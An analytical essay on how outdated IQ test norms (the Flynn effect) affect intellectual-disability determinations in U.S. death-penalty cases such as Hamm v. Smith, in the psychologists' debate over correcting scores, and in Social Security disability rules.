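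The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has been wary of adjusting IQ scores for old norms. A footnote in *Wiley v. Epps* (2010) describes the "so-called" Flynn effect and explains how "those who follow" it adjust scores. William Wiley, a Mississippi prisoner, had a full-scale score of 68 from one psychologist and a 78 on the WAIS-R in 1994. An expert testified that the 78 reflected thirteen years of inflation, which at 0.3 points a year brings it down to 74.1. That count starts in 1981, when the WAIS-R went on sale, but the test's norms were a few years older, so the expert probably subtracted too little. Wiley won his case even though the court did not endorse the adjustment. Syfert's *William Wiley v. Christopher Epps, Comm'r*, a page that tracks later citations, shows the footnote's wording repeated in a Fifth Circuit case from 2025.

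### How deference to state courts shapes outcomes

Most of these cases reached federal court through habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner challenges a conviction or sentence after ordinary appeals have failed. Under a 1996 statute, when a state court has already rejected a claim on its merits, a federal judge can grant relief only if the state decision was contrary to, or unreasonably applied, federal law that the Supreme Court has clearly established, or if it rested on an unreasonable view of the facts. The Eleventh Circuit, applying the first of these tests to another of Ferguson's claims, said that the error has to be beyond any "possibility for fairminded disagreement".

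This test is nearly impossible for a prisoner to meet when the claim rests on old norms. The Supreme Court has no clearly established rule about them, so a state court that refuses to adjust a score doesn't contradict any Supreme Court ruling. The prisoner can still argue that the refusal made the state court's view of the facts unreasonable, but that is hard to show when there are experts on both sides.

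Federal judges have more freedom when they owe the state court no deference. Walker got a fresh review because Virginia's courts had never decided his disability claim on the merits. Mississippi's Supreme Court had denied Wiley's claim without a hearing, which the Fifth Circuit considered unreasonable, so the federal judge could decide for himself. Ferguson got a new hearing after persuading the trial judge that Alabama's courts should not have decided his claim on evidence gathered before *Atkins*. Federal prosecutions involve no state ruling to defer to. Congress barred federal executions of intellectually disabled people in 1988, as *United States v. Davis* recounts. In *United States v. Hardy* (2010), the trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana discussed the Flynn effect in general, then turned to the defendant's own score, and found him intellectually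 disabled.

A fresh look at the evidence can go against the prisoner, as it did for Ferguson, and deference on appeal then favors the State. Appeals courts treat intellectual disability as a question of fact and overturn a trial judge's finding only for clear error. The Eleventh Circuit decided Ferguson's case and Joseph Smith's within three weeks of each other in 2023. Both men were on Alabama's death row, and King testified for the State against both. Ferguson had an unadjusted score of 69, and the judge adjusted all his scores for old norms. Smith had never scored below 72, and the courts used his scores as the psychologists had reported them. Ferguson still lost because his trial judge believed King, while Smith won because his trial judge didn't, and the appeals court found each judge's view of the evidence plausible.

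### Joseph Smith's five scores

Smith murdered Durk Van Dam during a robbery in 1997, two days after his release from prison. He took five IQ tests between 1979 and 2017. He scored 75 at age eight, and his school later placed him in a class for children with learning disabilities. He scored 74 in sixth grade, and by seventh grade he qualified for the programme for mildly disabled pupils. An expert testified that such programmes took children who had both an IQ below 75 and documented adaptive deficits, according to the court rulings that the State of Alabama (2025) filed with its appeal. Smith scored 72 in 1998, before his sentencing, 78 when a defence psychologist tested him, and 74 when King tested him in 2017.

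Alabama's courts rejected Smith's claim without a hearing, and in 2013 a federal judge deferred to them, calling his three scores at the time "fatal" to the claim. The Eleventh Circuit reversed in 2015. It held that the state court had unreasonably treated the matter as settled, since Smith's score of 72 could mean an IQ as low as 69 and Alabama had no strict cutoff. The Eleventh Circuit's *Joseph Clifton Smith versus Commissioner, Alabama Department of Corrections* (2023) describes the hearing that followed. King thought five scores so close together were enough evidence on their own. Smith's experts pointed to the margin of error, his failure in seventh and eighth grade, and his difficulties with social skills and communication. In 2021 the trial judge called it a close case and found Smith intellectually disabled.

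The Eleventh Circuit affirmed in 2023, and its opinion suggested that a prisoner meets the IQ requirement for intellectual disability whenever the bottom of the error range around his lowest score is 70 or below. The Supreme Court set that decision aside on November 4, 2024 and asked whether the Eleventh Circuit had applied that rule or had weighed all the evidence together. The Eleventh Circuit (2024) replied ten days later that its approach was "holistic" and affirmed again.

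Alabama appealed again, and the Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts may consider the cumulative effect of several IQ scores. The Court heard argument in *Hamm v. Smith* in December 2025 but dismissed the case on May 21, 2026 without deciding it. The unsigned order gives no reasons and leaves in place the ruling that Alabama may not execute Smith.

### Holistic review or a formula

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued in *Hamm v. Smith* that the Court was right not to intervene. None of the three experts at Smith's hearing had combined his scores by any formula, Alabama had not asked the trial judge to do so, and the parties agreed that the Constitution prescribes no single method. She saw no crisis in the lower courts, since Smith's lawyers had found only 43 cases involving several IQ scores in the 12 years after *Hall*. On the merits, she thought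 the trial judge had followed clinical practice by considering the range around each score and then interpreting all the scores alongside evidence of how the person functions.

Justice Samuel Alito replied that a test with no formula turns into a contest between experts. The lower courts had admitted that Smith's fate depended largely on which expert the judge believed. Alito also thought case-by-case judgment defeated the purpose of *Atkins*, which had replaced case-by-case sentencing with a categorical rule. He counted 56 cases with several scores rather than 43, and cited others still in progress. In one of them, *Busby v. Guerrero* (2026), Judge Stephen Higginson of the Fifth Circuit had written that judges need to be certain of the rule "in a matter of life and death". Another, *Saldaño v. Texas*, was a petition from a Texas prisoner with four scores. Alito cited both cases for the problem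 of combining scores, not for old norms.

Alito offered three acceptable ways to combine scores, and Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch joined that part of his opinion. The simplest is to take the median, if the 95% ranges around all the scores overlap. Smith's median is 74, well above the cutoff. Another is to have an expert judge informally where the scores cluster. Sotomayor pointed out that relying on an expert's judgment brings back the contest between experts that Alito wanted to avoid.

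Alito's most rigorous method is a composite score, which treats the tests as parts of one longer test. The usual formula for *k* scores is

$$C = 100+\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}(x_i-100)}{\sqrt{k+k(k-1)\bar r}}$$

where *x* stands for each score and *r̄* is the average correlation between the tests. Unless the tests correlate perfectly, the composite lies further from 100 than the average does, because scoring far below average on five tests is rarer than doing so on one. Smith's scores average 74.6. If the tests correlate at 0.9, his composite is 73.5, and if they correlate at 0.8, it is 72.3.

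Under Alito's rule, a court may reject a claim on IQ alone unless the range around the composite reaches 70. If each test has a reliability of 0.96, the 95% range is 70.8 to 76.3 with the higher correlation and 69.4 to 75.2 with the lower. Smith could therefore lose on his scores alone or be entitled to have the rest of his evidence heard, depending on which of these plausible correlations the court assumes. A formula makes the reasoning easier to check, which matters when a life depends on it. But experts could still dispute the correlation between a test Smith took as a child and one he took in his forties.

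The size of a score's range depends on the confidence level, which the Court has never specified. King's score of 74 had a 95% range of 70 to 79, which includes the cutoff of 70. Thomas preferred to cite the 90% range of 71 to 78, which lies entirely above it.

### What the Justices left out

No opinion in *Hamm v. Smith* mentions the Flynn effect, the age of any test's norms, or the edition of any test Smith took. The closest reference is in a line Thomas quotes from the 2013 ruling, which says Smith's childhood tests gave an "unadjusted score" above the cutoff. The American Psychological Association had told the Court in its brief that norms should be contemporary, but no justice addressed the point.

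A correction for old norms could have substantially lowered the lowest score, the 72 from 1998, depending on which edition of the Wechsler adult test the psychologist used. If he used the WAIS-R, whose norms dated from about 1978, deducting 0.3 points a year lowers the score to 66. If he used the WAIS-III, with norms from 1995, the score becomes 71. Either is possible, because the WAIS-III had only appeared in 1997 and the psychologist who tested Ferguson in December of that year still used the WAIS-R. The difference between the two corrected scores is larger than the margin of error that the courts considered for over a decade.

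Alito's formulas don't correct for old norms, because they take each score as given. If Smith's scores were on average 3 points too high, his composite (with a correlation of 0.9) falls from 73.5 to 70.4, with a range that easily includes 70. Alito's framework doesn't forbid a correction. He would stop judges from adjusting an estimate for facts about the defendant, such as depression on the day of the test, but the age of the norms is a fact about the test. He says in a footnote that a defendant may argue that particular scores are flawed, and he accepts "valid statistical analysis". A lawyer could fit an argument about old norms into that language, though Alito also says there is no reason for a score to come out too high.

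Sotomayor's approach allows the same evidence, because an expert can testify about it. The risk, as Ferguson's and Walker's cases illustrate, is that a judge can adjust the scores or leave them alone, explain the choice in a sentence, and expect the appeals court to accept it.

In a separate dissent, Thomas called for the Court to overrule *Atkins*, which would eliminate the question altogether. He argued that the Eighth Amendment originally restricted methods of punishment, not who may receive them. The common law spared people it called "idiots", but Thomas, relying on an earlier decision, put their IQs at around 25. No other Justice joined him. The federal government had asked the Court to take the narrower step of overruling *Hall* and *Moore*. If the Court did so, states could again apply a strict cutoff of 70 to a single printed score, and any points that old norms had added would count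 in full against the prisoner.

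## Should an individual's score be corrected for old norms?

Tavares Wright, a Florida prisoner sentenced to death, took four full IQ tests between the ages of 10 and 16, each with norms that were 19 years old. He scored 76, 80, 81 and 75. His lawyers put a chart of these scores in evidence in 2015. The *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, from Capital Collateral Regional Counsel, the state office that represents him, includes the same chart. Its second column deducts 0.3 points for each year of the norms' age, which lowers the scores to 70, 74, 75 and 69. None of the original scores meets a cutoff of 70, but two of the adjusted scores do, one of them only because the chart rounds 70.3 down to 70.

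The appendix also reprints articles in which psychologists argue about whether anyone should make that deduction. The argument for it runs like this:

1. An IQ cutoff of 70 picks out people at least two standard deviations below the population average at the time they take the test.
2. Old norms give the average of an earlier population, which did less well on the test.
3. Researchers know roughly how far the average has moved since.
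4. Subtracting that distance therefore gives the score the person would have had on up-to-date norms.

Reynolds, Niland and colleagues (2010), in *Failure to Apply the Flynn Correction in Death Penalty Litigation*, consider it indefensible to give a court anything less than the most accurate estimate available when a life depends on it. Gresham and Reschly (2011), in *Standard of practice and Flynn Effect testimony in death penalty cases*, argue that an unadjusted score is invalid and that failing to adjust it may breach professional testing standards. They cite Flynn's warning in *Tethering the Elephant* (2006) that without an adjustment, eligibility for execution becomes a lottery.

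The main opponents of correcting an individual's score are the psychologists Hagan, Drogin and Guilmette, who argued against it in *Adjusting IQ Scores for the Flynn Effect* (2008) and a shorter article in 2010. They accept that average scores have risen, but object to changing one person's score for that reason. Several people in this dispute have also been paid to take part in it. Hagan has testified for the prosecution in death penalty cases, and two of his critics, Mark Cunningham and Marc Tassé, disclose that they have testified for the defence.

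### Is 70 a number or a place in the population?

A judge can object to correcting a score for old norms on the ground that the legislature chose a number when it could have chosen a percentile. Hagan and colleagues point out that none of the 38 states that then had the death penalty required such an adjustment by statute. Alabama's definition names an IQ of 70. Florida's refers to standard deviations from the mean, which looks more helpful to a prisoner, but it doesn't specify whether that is the mean of the norm sample or of the people who would take the test today.

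The clinical definition is clearer. In its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) in *Hamm v. Smith*, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) describes intellectual disability as substantial difficulty in thinking and daily functioning compared with the general population. Reynolds and colleagues take this to mean the population on the day of the test. Fletcher, Stuebing and Hughes (2010) argue in *IQ Scores Should Be Corrected for the Flynn Effect in High-Stakes Decisions* that the standard for diagnosis changes with each generation if nobody corrects for old norms.

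Standards sometimes change on purpose. Gresham and Reschly recount that the AAIDD's predecessor lowered its IQ ceiling for diagnosing intellectual disability from 85 to 70 in 1973, which took about 14% of the population out of range. A professional body made that decision openly, but nobody decides how far aging norms shift a cutoff between editions of a test.

If the rule is about a fixed level of ability rather than rank, this part of the argument fails and the old norms may be the right ones. But this is a limited concern, because the diagnosis also requires serious limits in everyday skills, so a corrected IQ score alone doesn't protect someone who copes well.

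### From a group average to one person

Hagan and colleagues ask whether a change in a group's average applies reliably to a specific individual. The objection seems strong, because a rise in the national average doesn't show whether a particular person got better at the test.

Correcting a man's score for old norms leaves his raw result the same and changes only the average that the psychologist compares it with. Fletcher and colleagues compare using old norms to a paediatrician using a growth chart from another century. The child's height is correct, but the percentile is wrong. The man's original score was also a comparison with a group, one that almost certainly didn't include him. Someone who accepts that comparison can't reject the corrected one merely because it uses group data.

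A narrower version of the objection still holds. Drift differs between subtests, so two people with the same score on an old edition can get different scores on the new one. Figures from Fletcher and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the spread. On the non-verbal part of the Wechsler adult test, 240 people averaged about 3.4 points higher on the third edition than on the fourth, but the individual differences had a standard deviation of about 9 points. If those differences followed a bell curve, about a third of these people scored higher on the fourth edition.

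Most of that spread probably comes from practice, changes in content, and random error in both tests. It is a good reason to report a corrected score with a wide range around it, but not to leave the score uncorrected. Making no deduction is also a guess about the individual, and on average a less accurate one.

### How certain is the rate?

Hagan and colleagues call the annual rate a moving target. Flynn put it at 0.25 points in 1998 and at 0.29 in court testimony in 2010, and Hagan and colleagues attribute a figure of 0.33 to the AAIDD's manual. If the norms are 18 years old, those rates give deductions of 4.5, 5.2 and 5.9 points. The choice among them changes the score by at most 1.4 points, while making no deduction leaves it at least 4.5 points higher than any of them would. Flynn replied in the title of a 2009 article that courts that exclude such evidence favour "the certainly false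 over the approximately true".

From four comparisons of Wechsler editions, Fletcher and colleagues estimated that scores drift by about 3 points a decade, give or take 1. For norms that are 18 years old, that is an uncertainty of 1.8 points either way. A single score with a standard error of 3 already has a 95% range of 5.9 points either way, and adding the uncertainty about drift widens it only to about 6.1. Courts that tolerate measurement error in a score have little reason to object to the uncertainty about drift.

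But this is the precision of an average over several tests, and a court needs the rate for the specific test the person took. When Fletcher and colleagues pooled 14 comparisons between editions, the mean was 2.8 points a decade, but individual results ran from −1.2 to 9.2, far more variation than chance would produce. The two most extreme results both involved the WAIS-III and compared norms only six years apart, so converting them to a rate per decade magnifies any oddity in either set of norms.

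Flynn's reply also depends on real drift being above 0.15 points a year, because below that rate subtracting 0.3 points a year leaves a larger error than subtracting nothing. Drift between older Wechsler editions was generally faster than that, but Winter and colleagues found only 0.12 points a year between the two newest adult editions. At that rate, an uncorrected score on norms that are 18 years old is 2.2 points too high, while a score corrected by 0.3 points a year is 3.2 points too low.

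Both sides cite a study by Zhou, Zhu and Weiss (2010) on whether drift depends on ability. Hagan and colleagues use it to argue that the rate varies. Fletcher and colleagues find no evidence in it that the usual correction is too large for low scorers, and Reynolds and colleagues think low scorers may even need a larger one. But one statistical method in the study showed more drift at scores of 79 and below, while another gave different patterns for different tests. These results are too inconsistent to support a special rate for low scores, whether higher or lower.

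### A score of 74 on norms 18 years old

Suppose a man scores 74 on a test with 18-year-old norms and a standard error of 3 points. The last column of the table treats the error as a bell curve centred on the corrected score.

| Drift assumed (points a year) | Corrected score | 95% range | Chance that his true score is 70 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74.0 | 68.1 to 79.9 | 9% |
| 0.12 | 71.8 | 66.0 to 77.7 | 27% |
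| 0.3 | 68.6 | 62.7 to 74.5 | 68% |

If he must show that his IQ is more likely than not 70 or below, the rate decides his case. He succeeds at 0.3 and fails at 0.12. (The 68% is fragile. If the test's reliability is 0.96 and the calculation allows for regression to the mean, it falls to about 52%.)

The rate makes no difference if the court only asks whether the range around his score reaches 70, because all three ranges do. *Hall* requires a court to ask this before it can refuse to hear other evidence. The rate does matter for some higher scores. With these norms and this standard error, someone who scored 79, 80 or 81 gets to present other evidence at a rate of 0.3 but not at 0.12. Under a strict cutoff of 70, the outcome depends on the rate for scores of 73, 74 and 75. Newer norms reduce the number of scores affected, and with norms five years old, only a score of 71 is.

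The two rates come from different test editions, so they don't really conflict. A boy who scored 74 on the WISC-R in 1990 and a man who scored 74 on the WAIS-IV in 2025 both took tests with norms about 18 years old. The evidence supports a correction of about 0.3 points a year for the boy, which lowers his score to about 69, and about 0.12 points a year for the man, which lowers his to about 72. An expert who applies the same rate to both editions will get at least one score wrong.

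### What clinicians, publishers and professional bodies do

Hagan and colleagues base much of their case on common practice. They surveyed 358 directors of doctoral programmes in psychology and got 89 replies. Among those who had recently taught IQ testing, about nine in ten never taught students to recalculate a score for old norms, though 61% thought it moderately or very important that students consider the Flynn effect when interpreting one. Of the 28 board-certified school psychologists who sent usable replies, 94% had never adjusted a score. None of 14 textbooks recommended adjusting scores.

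The finding is believable despite the small samples, but it may not deserve much weight. Cunningham and Tassé (2010), in *Looking to Science Rather Than Convention in Adjusting IQ Scores*, object that it describes what psychologists usually do, not what the science supports. They note that bloodletting was once standard practice too. Some practitioners also follow the custom because they don't know about the problem. The paper cites a survey of 20 professionals who had evaluated defendants in capital cases, in which all 7 psychiatrists and 30% of the 13 psychologists didn't recognise the Flynn effect by name.

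Clinical custom also developed where the problem is smaller. A clinician planning support for a patient usually gives a recent test to learn how the patient is doing now, while a court may have to interpret a score from 1988. For this reason, the federal judge in *United States v. Davis*, whom Cunningham and Tassé quote, called clinicians' habits "completely irrelevant."

Hagan and colleagues make a better point when they ask why experts argue for the correction almost entirely in capital cases. If old norms inflate scores, they also inflate the scores of children who need special education and adults who apply for disability benefits. Cunningham and Tassé answer that accuracy matters more when the stakes are higher, which is true but doesn't explain why anyone should accept a known error elsewhere. Fletcher and colleagues are more consistent because they want the correction for special education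 and social security as well.

The AAIDD, the professional body closest to the subject, supports correction. Its 2007 user's guide, which Cunningham and Tassé quote, advises that when a test has aging norms, "a correction for the age of the norms is warranted". It recommends adjusting the reference group's average, which is equivalent to subtracting from the score. According to Winter and colleagues, the current American psychiatric manual also takes the effect into account. But the AAIDD doesn't want an IQ, corrected or not, to settle a diagnosis. In its 2025 brief, it describes diagnosis as a clinical judgment and asks clinicians to check the accuracy of each score before considering several together.

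Test publishers have been less clear. The publisher of the WAIS-III wrote in the test's manual that scores inflate by about 0.3 points a year and that publishers should update norms regularly. Yet in 2007 it declined to endorse Flynn's recommendation to adjust WAIS-III scores, and saw "no scientific justification for adjusting data to fit theory". Hagan and colleagues treat this as a rejection of correcting scores for old norms. Fletcher and colleagues disagree, because they think the publisher was answering Flynn's separate claim that the WAIS-III's norms had been faulty from the start. Flynn wanted to deduct 2.34 points for that fault, on top of the deduction for the norms' age.

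The confusion has reached at least one court, in a case that Fletcher and colleagues describe. The judge ruled against the prisoner, citing an email from a publisher's technical helpline that said the publisher didn't recommend correcting scores. Calls and emails asking for clarification had gone unanswered.

### Change the score, report the drift, or test again

The two camps differ less in practice than their papers' titles suggest. Both would have the psychologist report the score as obtained and explain that old norms may have inflated it. Cunningham and Tassé would also report the corrected score, while Hagan and colleagues would give only the explanation.

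Cunningham and Tassé's method is better when the law uses a cutoff. Telling a judge that a score is probably somewhat high is little help when the judge has to compare it with 70. Someone has to do the subtraction, and it is safer for the expert to do it in writing, with the norm year, the rate and the source of the rate, so that the other side can check it. Judges make mistakes when they do this arithmetic themselves, as the figures in Thomas Ferguson's case show.

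A new test on current norms needs no correction, and Hagan and colleagues rightly urge psychologists to use the latest edition. But a new test can't replace an old score, only supplement it, because it measures the defendant as an adult and courts also need to know what the defendant was like before 18. A prisoner who faces execution also has a reason to do badly, and one who has taken many tests may do better through practice.

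Comparing a person's scores on different tests can also help check the correction. Fletcher and colleagues describe an offender who scored 79 as a child in 1973, on norms about 25 years old, and then 68 and 71 as an adult on a much newer test. Subtracting 7.5 points from the childhood score gives 71.5, close to the adult scores. Reynolds and colleagues mention Earl Wesley Berry, whose scores on two editions of the Wechsler adult test, taken a month apart, differed by 7 points. The gap disappeared when Flynn corrected both scores. These are only anecdotes, chosen by people who favour the correction. With a standard error of 3 on each test, chance alone would produce a gap of 7 points or more about one time in ten.

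### Ethnic adjustments

If psychologists may correct a score for the age of the norms, perhaps they may also correct it for sex, culture or race. Cunningham and Tassé discuss this worry under the heading "Pandora's Box". By then, prosecution experts had already begun making such corrections upward, the direction that makes defendants eligible for execution.

*IQ, Intelligence Tests, "Ethnic Adjustments" and Atkins* (Sanger 2015) collects examples from eight states of experts proposing to add points, generally 5 to 15, to the scores of Black and Latino defendants, arguing that the tests underestimate people from those groups. In Texas, an expert who had not tested Ramiro Hernandez raised one of his scores from 62 to 70 by using what he called Mexican norms. The Fifth Circuit let the result stand, and the state executed Hernandez in 2014. Before *Hall*, Florida would not lower a score of 71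 for measurement error, yet its Supreme Court accepted testimony that a Black defendant's low scores were probably underestimates.

Cunningham and Tassé reply that the Flynn effect has deep scientific support and that correcting for it doesn't discriminate. This is too weak, because differences between groups' average scores are well documented too. The better reply is that updating old norms still compares a person with the whole population, using an updated figure for its average, whereas ethnic norms compare the person with only one part of that population. If an expert adds 10 points for a defendant's ethnicity, that defendant must score 60 or below on the general norms to meet a cutoff that everyone else meets at 70.

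Robert Heaton, the neuropsychologist whose work these experts draw on, developed ethnic norms to help detect brain injury, which requires a clinician to estimate how a patient would have performed before the injury. Sanger reports that Heaton rejects using them to diagnose intellectual disability. Sanger also shows that, by the same logic, an expert could keep narrowing the comparison group until it contained only the defendant, who would then have an IQ of 100.

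The experts defend their adjustments by arguing that an unadjusted score is itself unfair, because poor schooling, poverty or cultural bias lowered it. Bias is a legitimate concern, and in the 1980s a federal appeals court restricted California's use of IQ tests to place Black children in special education. But a claim of bias needs evidence about the test and the person, and in the cases Sanger collected, experts mostly offered little beyond the defendant's membership of a group. An Alabama expert also testified that factors such as poverty and abuse had "spuriously lowered" a defendant's score. If they damaged his ability to reason, however, the low score is accurate, and *Atkins* protects people with intellectual disability whatever caused it.

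Whether a change updates a reference or replaces it depends partly on the rule that uses the score, not only on the mathematics. A comparison group is legitimate when the rule requires it. IQ tests already compare people only with their own age group, and nobody objects, because the definition of intellectual disability concerns how someone functions among people of the same age. The question is harder for a defendant who grew up in another country and took the test in a second language. A psychologist may have good reason to choose a different test for him, or to say that no available score is reliable, but neither would justify adding 8 points to his score on the test he took.

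Anyone who relies on this distinction also has to accept it when it hurts the defence. Where a population's average has fallen, as in parts of Europe, updating the norms means adding points, so a man's score of 68 might be corrected to 72. An argument for using the lower score would have to rest on mercy or the burden of proof, because accurate norms would favour the prosecution.

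## How have agencies revised legal cutoffs when the reference moved?

The U.S. Social Security Administration applies IQ cutoffs to far more people than the courts do. More than a million people were receiving its benefits for intellectual disability, according to the National Research Council's *Mental Retardation* (2002), a study the agency commissioned. Children with intellectual disability were the largest diagnostic group, at 26%, among children on Supplemental Security Income, one of the agency's two disability programmes.

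When a population's average score rises, an agency can change its cutoff, require tests with newer norms, or change what it measures. Social Security kept its main cutoff at 70 and left the norms largely to test publishers. In 2017, at least fourteen years after the Council's advice, it changed which score it uses.

### The number in the rule

Social Security keeps a list of impairments it considers severe enough to be disabling regardless of age, education or work experience. Intellectual disability is listing 12.05 for adults and 112.05 for children.

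Until 2017, a claimant could meet the IQ part of the listing with any one of three scores at 70 or below. The Wechsler tests gave a verbal score, a "performance" score for non-verbal reasoning, and a full-scale score that combined them, and the agency accepted the lowest. Claimants with higher scores had to meet more requirements. Under a version the agency proposed in 2010 and described as similar to the existing one, a claimant with an IQ of 59 or lower only had to fit the general definition of the disorder. A claimant with an IQ between 60 and 70 also needed another severe impairment or marked limits in two areas of mental functioning.

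Under the current rule, which the Social Security Administration explains in *Revised Medical Criteria for Evaluating Mental Disorders* (2016), a claimant meets the IQ requirement with a full-scale score of 70 or below, or with a full-scale score of 71 to 75 and a verbal or performance score of 70 or below. The claimant must also have serious limits in everyday functioning and evidence that the disorder began before age 22. People too impaired to take a test can qualify if they depend on others for needs such as eating and dressing.

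A score of 76 is less harmful here than in a capital case. Staff can evaluate the claimant under the listings for other developmental or cognitive disorders. If none fits, the agency still assesses whether the person can work, given their age, education and work experience, so the score no longer decides the claim by itself.

### What moved, and who noticed

Social Security asked for the Council's study in 2000. The Council's committee accepted the usual figure of 3 points a decade and warned that norms more than 10 to 12 years old could cause "significant numbers" of people to be denied benefits they would qualify for on newer norms. It added that psychologists who used outdated norms risked losing their licences.

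Its most striking example was psychologists still using the WISC-R, the children's test with norms from 1972. Thirty years of drift would make scores about 9 points too high. The National Research Council thought that "many and possibly most" people functioning between 60 and 70 would then go unidentified. That is an understatement if the 9 points apply evenly, because everyone above 61 would score over 70, and on a bell curve that is about 96% of the people in that range.

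The committee recommended that norms for IQ tests be no older than 12 years, and that psychologists stop using an old edition once a new one was available. It derived the limit by asking how long drift takes to equal one standard error of measurement. For the WISC-III, the edition then current for children, the standard error was 3.2 points:

$$\text{maximum age of norms} = \frac{\text{standard error}}{\text{drift per year}} = \frac{3.2}{0.3} \approx 10.7 \text{ years}$$

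The formula is convenient, but it treats drift as random error. When drift reaches 3.2 points, the share of the population scoring at or below 70 has fallen from 2.3% to 1.3%, so a test that just satisfies the limit misses about two-fifths of the people it should identify.

The limit also depends on a rate that can change. Winter and colleagues found a rate of 0.12 points a year between the two newest adult Wechsler editions, and at that rate the same formula would set the limit for norms at 27 years.

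### Fourteen years to change the measure

The agency asked the public for ideas in March 2003 and published a proposal in August 2010, which drew 2,401 comments. Several commenters wanted the agency to wait for the next edition of the American psychiatric manual, which came out in May 2013. The agency published the final rule on September 26, 2016, and it took effect on January 17, 2017.

IQ was only a small part of the revision, which covered the agency's criteria for all mental disorders. The Social Security Administration's *Mental Disorders Rule Update* (2016) describes the revision as the most comprehensive since 1985. The publisher of the Wechsler adult test collected new norms in 2007 and 2008 and released a new edition before the agency published its proposal. Claimants who took that edition were therefore compared with a newer reference group while the old rule was still in force.

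The agency's main change to the IQ requirement followed another part of the Council's advice. The committee considered the full-scale score a better measure of general intelligence than the part scores, and thought nobody with a full-scale score above 75 should qualify, however low their part scores. One member, Keith Widaman, dissented. He regarded verbal knowledge and reasoning as separate broad abilities, and would have accepted a score of 70 or below on either.

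The Social Security Administration says it "largely adopted" the recommendation, but its rule is more generous to claimants. The Council would have allowed a part score only if there was reason to doubt the full-scale score. The agency lets a claimant with a full-scale score of 71 to 75 use a part score without showing such a reason.

Commenters had also asked the agency to give claimants the benefit of measurement error. The agency offered the range from 71 to 75 as a partial answer, but this helps only people with uneven scores. A claimant who scores 72 on all three measures fails the IQ requirement, even though random error affects them as much as anyone else.

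A rough calculation allows a comparison between the change of measure and the drift that the agency did not correct. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve, that verbal and performance scores correlate at 0.75, and that the full-scale score weights them equally. (Real full-scale scores also include tests of memory and speed.)

| Rule and norms | Share of the population meeting the IQ requirement |
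|---|---|
| Old rule, current norms | 3.8% |
| New rule, current norms | 3.3% |
| New rule, scores 2 points too high | 2.4% |
| New rule, scores 6 points too high | 1.2% |

On these assumptions, 2 points of drift exclude more people than the change from the lowest score to the full-scale score does, and 6 points exclude about four times as many as that change. The 2-point comparison is sensitive to the correlation. If the correlation is 0.6, the old rule covers 4.2%, and the change of measure excludes about as many people as 2 points of drift. These figures are shares of the whole population, not of claimants, and many people who meet the IQ requirement would not meet the requirement on everyday functioning.

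One commenter raised a problem other than drift, arguing that the WAIS-IV could inflate full-scale scores relative to older Wechsler tests. It gave more weight to working memory and processing speed, on which people with intellectual disability may do relatively well. The commenter proposed a narrower index that leaves out the subtests for those two abilities. The agency refused, saying the full-scale score is more reliable and valid because it draws on ten subtests instead of six.

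A test's reliability does little to answer a claim that its scores are systematically too high. But the agency's decision fits the evidence from adults near the cutoff, who scored about 3 points lower on the WAIS-IV than on its predecessor. If the new weighting did inflate their scores, the newer norms lowered them by more.

### What the agency does about old norms

The Social Security Administration sets out its detailed policy in instructions to staff, *Using Intelligence Tests to Evaluate Cognitive Disorders, Including Intellectual Disorder* (2023). A test's norms, among other things, must meet "contemporary psychometric standards", but the instructions set no maximum age and don't mention the Flynn effect. Staff must not correct scores ("Do not raise or lower an IQ score") or allow for measurement error, even though, according to the instructions, a true score may lie 3 to 5 points from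 the reported one.

The agency's closest thing to an age limit applies to tests it pays for. When it sends a claimant to a psychologist, it will not pay for testing with an old edition more than two years after a new one comes out. Otherwise, psychologists use their own judgment, and the agency expects them to choose the most recently normed edition in most cases.

This limit runs from the date of the next edition, so the agency can keep buying the old test for longer if the publisher is slow to replace it. The WAIS-5 did not come out until 2024, so the agency could buy the WAIS-IV until 2026, when its norms were about 18 years old.

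The Council's 12-year limit would have ruled out the WAIS-IV from about 2020, but no newer edition came out for roughly four more years. Psychologists would have had to use another publisher's test, or the agency would have had to waive the limit. The agency's looser rule avoided that gap and introduced fairly little error, because WAIS-IV scores turned out to be only about 2 points too high. But nobody could have known this until the publisher tested people on both editions. If the scores had drifted at the older rate of 3 points a decade, they would have been more than 5 points too high.

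Drift can also rule out one way of qualifying for benefits before another. A claimant with a full-scale score of 71 to 75 needs a low verbal or performance score to qualify, and these can drift at different rates. Pietschnig and Voracek's average rates imply that 18 years would add about 4 points to scores on tests of knowledge and 7 to scores on tests of reasoning. On those figures, old norms would do more harm to a claimant relying on a low performance score. The National Research Council cited a 1999 study that suggested instead that verbal material changed most, but Pietschnig and Voracek drew on far more data.

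The agency is stricter about whom the norms describe than about when the publisher collected them. It rejects most Spanish-language IQ tests because they lack norms for Spanish speakers living in the United States. One test fails because its norms come mostly from places such as Central America and Spain, and two fail because they use norms from the Puerto Rican census. The agency adds that one of those two is "anchored to an outdated edition" of the Wechsler children's test. So it does recognise outdated norms as a defect, at least in a test that it also faults for another reason.

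### How long a person's score lasts

The agency has detailed limits on the age of a score, but they address changes in the child rather than in the reference. A child's IQ can change as the child develops, so a result from age 6 may be a poor guide to the same child's IQ at 10. The Council and the agency both set limits for this reason.

| Age when tested | Council's advice (2002) | Agency's guideline (2023) |
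|---|---|---|
| Early childhood | 1 year from age 3 to 6 | 1 year before age 7, or 2 if the IQ is below 40 |
| School age | 3 years | 2 years, or 4 if the IQ is below 40 |
| Adulthood | 5 years from age 18 to 50, then 3 | No limit from age 16, if the score fits the person's current functioning |

For children under 16, the Social Security Administration (2023) allows a little leeway but tells staff not to rely on a score more than six months past these limits.

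The adult guideline makes sense because a person's intelligence is stable, but it can preserve an error from old norms for decades. Suppose a boy of 16 scored 75 on the WISC-R in 1990, when its norms were 18 years old. On 1990 norms he would have scored just under 70. If neither of his part scores was 70 or below, his 75 does not meet the IQ requirement, and the agency may still treat that score as current when he is 50.

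A new test is the practical remedy, because Social Security staff generally use the most recent acceptable result. This favours newer norms without anyone calculating a correction. It is also simpler than the composite Justice Alito proposed for capital cases, which would have given Joseph Smith's childhood scores the same weight as his latest one. Under Social Security's approach, Smith's latest score of 74 would count, and he would meet the IQ requirement only if a part score from that test was 70 or below.

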